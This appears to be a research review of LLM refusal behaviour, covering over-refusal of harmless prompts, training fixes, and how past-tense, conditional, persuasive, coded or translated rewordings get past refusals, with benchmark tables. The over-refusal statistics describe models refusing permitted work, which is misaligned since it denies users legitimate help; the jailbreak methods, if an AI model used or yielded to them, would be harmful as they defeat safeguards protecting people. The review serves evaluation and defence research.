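In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts in ten categories and turn each into five prompts that only looked harmful. Three other models voted on whether the new prompts were safe, and about 80,000 passed. A hard subset of these contains prompts that several leading models refused.

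Some prompts in the hard subset may be harmful. When Cui and colleagues compared the vote with expert labels, it had passed 16% of the harmful prompts. They estimate that at most about 1.8% of the prompts that pass are harmful, but that could still be 1,440 out of 80,000, more than the whole hard subset. Models are especially likely to refuse harmful prompts, so selecting for refusals would concentrate these mistakes in the subset.

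### Results for recent models

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* includes results from August 2026 for six models released in 2025 and 2026. Each model answered every prompt once, and an answer counted as a refusal only if both judge models classified it as one. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts that look harmful, while the HarmBench prompts are harmful.

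| Model | XSTest, harmless | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

These models answer nearly everything in XSTest. That is a big improvement on Llama 2, but the questions have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. The models still refuse many requests in the newer tests.

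The table counts only refusals that the models wrote. For Opus 5, a separate classifier in Anthropic's service blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts and 34.6% of the HarmBench prompts. Users would therefore get no answer to 23.6% of the OR-Bench prompts, mostly because of the classifier rather than the model's refusal training.

Explaining a legitimate purpose doesn't always help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that a legal context made small models refuse more harmless prompts, and that invoking legal authority could also increase refusals. Campbell and colleagues saw the same effect when computer network defenders said they had authorisation. People trying to get around refusals often claim authority too, so such claims may now trigger refusals, but this explanation is untested.

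### Training on reasons without the refusal

A typical refusal in safety data begins with a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then gives reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what models learn from each part. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful prompts. The prompts stayed the same, but one version of the answers had the statement followed by the reasons, and another had only the reasons. A model trained on reasons alone might respond to a question about blowing up a house by explaining that this is illegal and dangerous, without saying that it won't help.

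The table shows the share of prompts that each model answered. The harmful prompts come from a test set called MaliciousInstruct.

| Model | Harmless XSTest prompts: statement and reasons | Harmless XSTest prompts: reasons only | Harmful prompts: statement and reasons | Harmful prompts: reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 75% | 0% | 6% |
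| Gemma 2 9B | 44% | 68% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 65% | 2% | 3% |

Training on reasons alone greatly reduced false refusals, with little or no loss of safety. The small increases in harmful answers may be judging errors, since a second judge, GPT-5.1, rated 2% or less of answers as harmful for every model and both versions. On four other safety benchmarks, which include jailbreak prompts, an average of 20% of Llama's answers were harmful after training on reasons alone, compared with 21% after training on both parts. For Mistral, the averages were 15% and 16%.

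Cutting the reasons to one sentence, about as long as the refusal statement, preserved most of the benefit, so the length of the answers doesn't explain the difference. The ranking also held with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

The refusal statement's fixed place at the start seems to matter more than its meaning. When Kim and Kim moved the statement to the end, Llama answered 60% of the harmless prompts instead of 39%. When they kept the reasons but replaced the statement before them with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44%, although that phrase isn't a refusal. Using 15 different refusal statements raised the figure from 39% to 55%. A fixed opening gives the model the same first few tokens to predict for every harmful prompt, and the model can apparently learn to predict them from superficial cues.

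Kim and Kim also tested individual words. They added the refusal statement only to training answers whose prompts contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and the other answers gave only reasons. With "shoot" as the chosen word, the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. The share also fell for "drug", "steal" and "kill", but by less. For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the chosen word was any of the other four, so most of that drop was not specific to "money". Each word had only 50 test prompts. The experiment is still more direct evidence for refusal triggers than a correlation, because it changed only some of the answers and kept the prompts the same.

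Even the models trained on reasons alone refused or sidestepped 25% to 35% of the harmless XSTest questions, far more than the commercial models of 2026. The experiment identifies one cause of false refusals but does not fully show how to avoid them.

### Harmless examples that match the harmful ones

Developers can also keep the usual refusals and add better harmless examples. Xue and colleagues did this with 248 matched examples, their harmless remnants paired with helpful answers. The table compares these with the 22,000 or so general instructions, for the uncensored Llama 3 model:

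| Share of prompts refused | Before refusal training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary user requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts from *SORRY-Bench* | 14.3% | 98.6% | 92.1% |

With the matched examples, the model did much better on every harmless set, though it still refused more than before refusal training. But the matched examples also raised attack success on the *SORRY-Bench* prompts, from 1.4% to 8.0% with supervised fine-tuning and from 8.2% to 25.3% with reinforcement learning. All these figures come from a keyword rule, so some of the attacks counted as successful may have yielded nothing useful.

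The two sets of harmless examples differ in both size and content, but Xue and colleagues also tested a set about as large as the matched one, made of looser rewordings of the matched examples. With this set, the model refused 55% to 60% of ordinary requests, much as it did with the 22,000 general examples. So the benefit came from how closely the examples matched the harmful prompts. A model can learn to tell general instructions from harmful prompts by almost any difference in topic or style, but a matched example shares most of its content with the harmful prompt, so the model has to use the harmful part to distinguish them.

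### Refusing part of a topic

Some developers want a model to refuse certain requests within a topic but answer the rest. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen 3 8B refuse political manipulation and propaganda while still answering factual questions about politics. They all work for the company Multiverse Computing, and their results come mostly from comparing versions of their own method.

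López-Ávila and colleagues had the model write its own training refusals. They gave it harmful political prompts with an instruction to refuse, and a classifier checked each answer. After one attempt, 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.9%) had no accepted refusal. Researchers usually drop such prompts, but these are probably the ones the model is least inclined to refuse, so dropping them leaves a gap where training examples are most needed. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions left only 79 prompts without a refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that filling the gap this way produced a better model than the alternatives they tried, so its practical value is still unclear.

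Training only on these refusals raised the refusal rate for harmful political prompts from 9.5% to 84.8%. Unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, although the training prompts were all political. But refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the apparent generalisation was a tendency to refuse anything that looked suspicious, which tests on harmful prompts alone would not have revealed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense can similarly make it refuse harmless ones.

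López-Ávila and colleagues then added about 5,000 harmless prompts from pairs of harmless and harmful prompts on the same subject. In one test pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the other is a request for an argument that its conduct was malicious. Many people would consider the second request legitimate too, and the definition of a false refusal depends on the developer's policy. With the added prompts, refusals of harmless prompts in new pairs fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

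In a related comparison, adding harmless prompts from such pairs cut refusals of the harmless prompts in the pairs from 53.0% to 4.6% but left the XSTest refusal rate at 13.2%, which fits the idea that examples mainly affect similar prompts. XSTest refusals did fall when the researchers added nearly 12,000 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording, but they had generated those prompts from a list that included all ten XSTest prompt types.

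### Must fewer false refusals mean more missed harmful requests?

Models that refuse more harmful prompts often refuse more harmless ones too. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rates across 32 models, where 1 would mean an identical order. For the six newer models in the table above, the rank correlation between the OR-Bench and HarmBench columns is 0.94. But Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship between false refusals and harmful compliance in 21 open models. The two studies used different tests, and the OR-Bench prompts are close to the boundary between harmful and harmless, where a model's general readiness to refuse probably matters most.

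Changing only how readily a model refuses forces a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt that stressed safety, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones. OpenAI's updates to the model between 2023 and 2024 had the opposite effect. Its refusal rate on the hard subset of harmless prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of harmful prompts. GPT-4 models refused about as few harmless prompts as that version and far more harmful ones, so better models can avoid the trade-off.

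Gupta and Tanwisuth's d′ shows how much the training changes in this section helped models tell harmful requests from harmless ones:

| Change in training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons only (Llama, XSTest) | 98% → 94% | 61% → 29% | 1.8 → 2.1 |
| Matched examples (ordinary requests) | 98.6% → 92.1% | 57.2% → 21.1% | 2.0 → 2.2 |
| Matched examples (OR-Bench, hard subset) | 98.6% → 92.1% | 99.9% → 59.2% | −0.8 → 1.2 |
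| Political pairs | 91.9% → 87.7% | 32.9% → 4.2% | 1.8 → 2.9 |

In every row, the model missed more harmful requests but got better at telling them apart from harmless ones. A developer could use some of that improvement to catch more harmful requests by giving refusals more weight in training. If d′ for the political pairs stayed at 2.9 while the developer brought refusals of harmful prompts back up to 91.9%, the model would refuse about 7% of the harmless ones, compared with 32.9% originally. None of these studies tested this, and d′ might not stay constant. Still, the missed harmful requests seem to result more from where each model's threshold ended up than from an unavoidable tradeoff.

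Better training examples can't help when harmless and harmful users send the same words. A shopkeeper might ask about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them, and a thief could ask the same question. The model has to treat both alike, so the developer must decide whether it is worse to refuse the shopkeeper or to help the thief, or else train the model to give an answer that helps the shopkeeper more than the thief.

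## Why can rewording a request change the answer?

Rewording a request can change the answer because models respond partly to the request's form, such as whether it is a command or a question, and partly to the harm it could do. Rewording can also slightly change what the user is asking for, so a different answer is not always a mistake.

### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. The first, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety data does, so a model can understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. The second, competing objectives, is that developers also train models to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. These goals can conflict with refusal when a harmful request comes with harmless instructions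 that are hard to follow while refusing.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They got on-topic answers to all 32 harmful prompts in a set based on the companies' own safety tests. Many attacks from that period no longer work well. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models two years later, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 largely resisted several of the older styles of attack.

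The distinction has remained useful longer than the attacks. Mismatched generalisation and the density hypothesis both predict weak refusals where the safety data has few similar prompts, but mismatched generalisation adds that the model must be able to understand the prompt. Results from *SORRY-Bench*, which put harmful requests into four codes, fit this. Seven of eight models helped less often than with uncoded requests, mainly because they couldn't read the codes and wrote nonsense. GPT-4o helped more often with two of the four codes.

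### Questions about the past

A request in plain language can get past a model's refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one up to 20 times as a question about the past. They did the same with the future tense.

The table gives the attack success rates. GPT-4 judged all columns except the last, for which Llama 3 70B applied a stricter rule that required specific details.

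| Model | Original request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% | 51% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 39% | 82% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42% | 83% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% | 56% |

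R2D2 did worst according to GPT-4, although its developers had trained it specifically to resist attacks. That training used strings of characters found by an automatic search, which look nothing like ordinary questions about the past.

GPT-4o complied with 57% of the 100 requests after one rewording and 88% after up to 20 rewordings. The other 12 requests failed on every try. If every request had an independent 57% chance on each try, practically all of them would have succeeded, so GPT-4o refused some requests far more reliably than others.

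Those 12 requests may still have had a small chance of success. On a different set of 50 requests, Andriushchenko and Flammarion succeeded on all 50 with 100 tries per request. Every try used both a new wording and new random draws, so the results don't show how much of the success came from the rewording and how much from the randomness.

For most models, nearly all the reworded requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm succeeded, while those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content succeeded less often. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that the second group contains more words that reveal the harm. The rewording may also change these requests more, because someone who wants an abusive message or a false news story wants a finished text, and a question about the past asks for an account of events instead. For example, a request for ten fake reviews becomes a question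 about how businesses used to fake them.

### What adding past-tense refusals did

Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe the main cause is a lack of past-tense examples in the refusal data. To see whether such examples would help, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in different numbers of ordinary conversations to vary the share of refusals in the training data.

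| Refusals in the mix | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mix had the same number of refusals, so the over-refusal rate depended on the number of ordinary conversations, which was about 19,000 in the 2% mix and only about 900 in the 30% mix. With 50 test requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

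This experiment shows that a few hundred examples can largely close the gap, but it doesn't show that the lack of those examples caused it, because enough refusals would teach a model to decline almost anything. A model that has learned to refuse past-tense questions could easily refuse a history student's harmless questions too. The study did not check for this, since the harmless requests in its over-refusal test covered similar topics but were not about the past.

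### Is it reasonable to answer questions about the past?

People who ask how something happened are usually curious or studying, so a model that answers more questions about the past may be making a sensible guess. The reasoning summaries of OpenAI's o1 models are consistent with this. In successful attacks, the summaries often described a request as possibly harmful and then as a historical question.

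Two answers that OpenAI published as failures show how much such answers vary. Claude Opus 4 described how people had promoted racism, listing segregation laws, propaganda and biased schoolbooks, much as a textbook would. OpenAI's o4-mini described how restaurants had deceived health inspectors, in enough detail for a dishonest owner to copy. Describing a method in the past tense doesn't make it less usable, so assuming that the user is curious justifies giving an account of events but not instructions.

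Lenient judging explains part of the effect. Under the stricter judge, GPT-4o's rate fell from 88% to 65%, o1-preview's fell from 78% to 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by more than half. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also noted that many of the o1 models' answers were too general to be very useful. But GPT-4o's 65% is still far above the 1% for the original requests.

### Commands and questions

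The original requests were commands, so turning them into questions about the past changed both the tense and the type of sentence. To separate the two, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (*Mood Matters*, 2026) put the same 100 harmful requests into eight grammatical forms and gave each version ten times to each of 16 open models. For every model, attacks succeeded most often with conditional, hypothetical phrasing. The success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for commands, depending on the model.

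Klerings and colleagues then trained three versions of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on a tenth of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mix. One version had no safety data. In the other two, safety data made up 1% of the mix, with prompts that were all commands in one version and in varied forms in the other. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the forms.

| Form of the request | No safety data | Commands only | Varied forms |
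|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Question, present tense | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, future tense | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Question, past tense | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

In the commands-only model, turning a command into a present-tense question raised the rate from 0% to 38%, and putting the question in the past tense raised it to 58%. About two-thirds of the total increase therefore came from asking a question. The future tense added almost nothing, so the future-tense results from 2024 may mostly reflect the change from commands to questions.

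The experiment supports mismatched generalisation more directly than the 2024 repair did, because it started from a model without refusal training. Refusals learned from commands carried over completely to other commands, partly to questions and hardly to conditionals. But even without any safety data, results for the different forms ranged from 27% to 90%, so some of the pattern must come from elsewhere, such as pretraining or refusals in the general conversations.

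Varied safety data cut the rate at which the model failed to refuse to 13% or less for every form except commands, where it made the model worse. Klerings and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result on commands. The varied data contained fewer refusals of commands, and the rest of the mix still consisted largely of commands with helpful answers, which is a case of competing objectives. They describe the result as cutting the worst-case rate from 85% to 8%, but commands had the highest rate after the change, at 23%.

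Commands also make up most of the full supervised fine-tuning sets, at 73% of prompts in Tülu 3 and 87% in Olmo 3. The safety data in both is more balanced, yet the finished models still refuse requests in some forms less reliably than in others. If the imbalance in the full sets causes this, then both the ordinary examples and the safety data affect how refusals generalise.

The models' activations apparently still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when the form changes. Klerings and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from harmful and harmless commands, and it was about 70% accurate on both commands and the other forms. That is only moderately better than guessing, so the classifier could miss small differences between forms. In a small Gemma model, they found an internal feature that responds to commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every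 harmful question, statement and conditional that it had previously answered. Strengthening random features had this effect only 18% of the time.

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that making models larger would not be enough to solve these problems, and the results so far are consistent with this. In three of the eight model families that Klerings and colleagues tested, the larger model was more sensitive to grammatical form than the smaller one.

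### Retests on newer models

At the end of 2025, leading models were still weak at refusing harmful questions phrased in the past tense. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 harmful requests about crimes relevant to West Africa, such as local fraud schemes and tampering with electricity meters. The table shows the share of answers that the judge rated safe when the requests were in English.

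| Model | Present tense | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7% | 8.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.0% | 15.0% | 56.7% |

The present-tense versions were already questions, so this test isolates tense better than the 2024 study did. The future tense made these models safer, which suggests that the 2024 increase for future-tense questions came from rephrasing commands as questions. The absolute figures are harder to interpret because the judge may have marked harmless history as unsafe. It followed a strict rubric and rated most present-tense answers from two of the models unsafe.

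Training can make a large difference to whether rewording works. In OpenAI's tests from mid-2025, past-tense questions were the most effective technique against Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted them better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in more consistently. OpenAI published no figures for individual techniques, and its automatic grader made many errors, particularly on the Claude models' answers.

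Newer models can still be vulnerable when attackers keep revising a request. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the strongest automated method succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of harmful requests, depending on the model, counting an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges agreed. These figures are not comparable with those from the past-tense studies, which used different requests, methods and judging rules.

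### Slang, jargon and persuasion

Many other changes in wording make models more or less likely to refuse. *SORRY-Bench* includes 20 variants of each request, five of them translations. The table shows how many percentage points each of the other 15 added to or subtracted from the share of requests that eight models from 2023 and 2024 helped with.

| Change to the request | Smallest change | Largest change | GPT-4o |
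|---|---|---|---|
| Question instead of command | −13 | +2 | +2 |
| Slang | −11 | +12 | +12 |
| Uncommon dialect | −4 | +14 | +14 |
| Technical terms | +8 | +19 | +19 |
| Role play | −4 | +30 | +5 |
| Misspellings | −2 | +12 | +5 |
| Persuasion (five kinds) | 0 | +67 | +52 to +65 |
| Codes (four kinds) | −68 | +16 | −30 to +16 |

Using technical terms was the only change in writing style that made every model more helpful. Persuasion had by far the largest effect, but some answers to persuasive prompts are hard to judge because they looked helpful without resolving the request.

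Six of the eight models in *SORRY-Bench* refused questions slightly more often than commands, which seems to contradict *Mood Matters*. But the two studies measured refusal differently. *SORRY-Bench* took one answer per request, while *Mood Matters* took ten and checked whether any was harmful, so rare harmful answers count for more. The *SORRY-Bench* requests are also milder on the whole. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) relabelled 390 of them and found only 296 clearly harmful. Nobody has run both tests on the same models, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

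Tone can also matter. *Say It Differently* (2025) compares eleven tones, from polite to threatening, and Klerings and colleagues cite it as evidence that emotional wording makes models comply more often. Models can accept one wording of a harmless request and refuse another. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests for this with 10,000 prompts, grouped into sets of close paraphrases. A model's overall rate of false refusals did not reliably show how inconsistent it was, and stricter models were not always less consistent.

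Changing what a request asks for can affect the answer much more than changing its stated purpose. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports a test in which researchers rewrote 265 borderline requests to ask for something harmless on the same topic. In 263 cases, the model then answered every time. In a separate test of 100 requests, the researchers changed only who would benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the time when the stated aim was to help others and 76.5% when it was self-serving, a difference well within the margin of error.

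## Why are refusals weaker in some languages?

Refusals are often weaker in low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data. The internal signals that lead a model to refuse in English seem to be fainter in these languages. Some models, however, refuse least reliably in English.

Most safety data is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. The density hypothesis therefore predicts weaker refusals in almost every other language. But languages that lack safety data usually lack pretraining text too, so a model may fail to refuse a harmful request in Yoruba simply because it understands little Yoruba.

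### How large is the gap?

In 2023, researchers found that translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The rate for high-resource languages was below 15%.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured how often three open models refused prompts in 23 languages. They translated the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts into each language and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts in the ten languages with more than 1% of the archive, such as English, Polish and Japanese. The models refused 78.9% in the seven languages with between 0.1% and 1%, such as Arabic and Hindi, but only 43.9%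 in the six languages with less than 0.1%. In those six languages, they also refused 9.8% of the harmless prompts.

The table shows the refusal rates in those six languages, with harmful prompts first and harmless ones second.

| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9% / 9.0% | 86.2% / 1.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% |
| Amharic | 4.4% / 5.4% | 72.7% / 14.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% |
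| Burmese | 29.5% / 8.4% | 54.9% / 3.8% | 40.2% / 8.0% |
| Khmer | 31.1% / 7.0% | 74.3% / 5.4% | 44.8% / 5.2% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% / 11.6% | 67.0% / 5.8% | 40.9% / 4.8% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% / 39.8% | 66.6% / 30.4% | 20.8% / 9.8% |

Aziz and colleagues call the failure selective because the models mostly kept answering harmless prompts as usual. In a few cases, however, refusals barely distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qwen's d′ in Yoruba was about 0.1, and in Amharic it refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. By comparison, Gemma's d′ in Swahili was 3.4. Some of the Yoruba answers counted as refusals may not be refusals. GPT-4o-mini, which classified the answers, matched human labels on 92.5% of 600 answers, but its errors more often labeled a non-refusal as a refusal than the reverse.

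In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model in three more languages. The non-refusal rate was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The number of speakers matters less than the amount of text. Yoruba has about nine times as many native speakers as Belarusian but fewer language-technology resources, and the model refused far less often in Yoruba.

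Refusals of harmless prompts can also change with language. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two small open models in English and 11 other languages. One model became less safe on harmful prompts outside English. The second refused harmful prompts about as often as in English, but its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

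### Some models are weaker in English

Newer and larger models do not all show the same gap. *How I Aligned Your Model* tests eight open models on 200 HarmBench requests in English and on versions of them in up to 60 languages. A language model made these versions by replacing the harmful terms in each request with blanks, translating the rest and filling the blanks with new terms. Filling them with harmless terms gave matching harmless prompts. The table shows six of the eight models.

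| Model | Attack success, English originals | Attack success, translated versions | Refusals of matching harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo's result fits the density hypothesis, since Olmo's safety data comes from English datasets. Llama's result is the reverse. The translated requests contain different harmful terms from the originals, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the terms. With only 200 English requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

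An attack success rate can't show whether a failure is due to the model, the prompt or the language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate these with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Their formula is

probability of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

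It has four main parameters:

- θ is how safely a model answers in general.
- β is how hard it is to answer a given prompt safely in English.
- γ is how much harder a language makes every prompt.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, beyond what the rest of the formula predicts.

The other two parameters are adjustments. A model's δ raises or lowers its safety in a particular language, and a prompt's α is larger the more sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

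If θ is 3, β and δ are 0, and α is 1, the model answers the prompt safely 95% of the time in English. If γ is 0.5 for Swahili, the probability of a safe answer in Swahili is 92%. If this prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in Swahili, the probability falls to 73%.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to 1.9 million answers. They used 315 prompts from MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, where a configuration is a model with particular sampling settings, such as temperature. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language.

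Of the 61 configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers read 300 answers from such configurations and found models giving detailed help in English where they gave a short refusal in a low-resource language.

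The count of 22 overstates how common the exceptions are, because the 61 configurations come from only 16 models. But on XSafety, a second multilingual test set, 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English. This time they included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer from Grok, so the exceptions are not confined to one company or one set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for them. One possibility is that developers who want a permissive model do most of their tuning in English, which would lower refusals in English more than in other languages.

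The amount of training text still mattered for individual prompts. After allowing for each language's general effect, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder to answer safely than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest values of τ were concentrated in physical topics such as theft and weapons. More prompts also got a mixture of safe and unsafe answers in low-resource languages, so testing each prompt only once is less reliable in those languages.

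### Bad translations, garbled answers and weak judges

Translation can remove the harm from a request. Zhang and colleagues found that "hot-wire a car" in MultiJail had become "warm a car" in one language, so a model that answered the translated request would not be failing to refuse a harmful one. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations and judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible.

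Translation errors explain some of the oddest results but little of the overall gap. Measures of translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered none of 75 English requests unsafely, but it did so for 35 of 375 translated ones (9.3%). Keeping only the translations on which two translation systems roughly agreed changed the rate of unsafe answers in each language by at most 2.4 percentage points.

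Poor comprehension by the model is a bigger problem, and its effect depends on what is being measured. Nguyen and colleagues found many answers that merely translated the request back into English. Such answers raise the non-refusal rate, but a reliable harm judge would not count them as successful attacks.

Aziz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 61% of harmful prompts in Swahili, while *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports that it gave unsafe answers to 10.7%. The prompts and judges differ, so we can't use the gap between the two figures to calculate exactly how many answers were useless. But users probably got much less harmful help than the non-refusal rate suggests.

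A model's poor understanding of a language can also hide a risk. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tests six models with 400 harmful prompts in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. For most models the attack success rate was higher than in English, and for GPT-4o mini it was 23 points higher in Yoruba. Most of the models understood Yoruba poorly, which kept their attack success rates lower than they would otherwise have been but didn't make the models safe. A later version that understands the language better but is no better at refusing could give more help with harmful requests.

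*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of answers that contained no harm. Among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, misunderstandings made up 20% to 46% of these answers in six languages other than English, and generic replies made up another 7% to 29%. Larger models refused more often in every language tested, including English. Misunderstandings were rarer in the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Only the Grok family showed signs of them, and a check found them in 2.2% of answers. Correcting for these changed the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point, so misunderstandings can't explain why Grok did better outside English.

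The judge may not understand the language well either. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* reduces this problem by showing the judge the English original of each prompt, but the judge still has to read the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 300 answers in ten languages, and the two agreed on whether an answer was safe at least 93% of the time. But they had native speakers for only three of the languages other than English and used Google Translate for the rest, so a bad translation could mislead the human checkers too.

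### Harms that depend on the culture

A perfect translation can still be a poor test if the harm is specific to another country. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to an American racial slur. Five of those 12 requests seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone in the other language.

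Translated tests also miss harms that English-speaking authors did not think of. Mustafa and Wu's review of 37 benchmarks, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, found that this problem is common in safety tests. *How I Aligned Your Model* addresses this by filling the blanks in its translated requests with local groups, events and institutions.

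The local details did not generally make attacks more successful, and on the HarmBench requests they lowered the attack success rate for five of seven models. But the local and generic versions often succeeded on different requests. With the rest of the wording held fixed, fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in at least one version succeeded in both. Of those that succeeded in only one, about 45% did so in the version with local details. A test that uses only translated terms would therefore miss many failures, even if its average attack success rate looked right.

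### Does the model recognise the harm?

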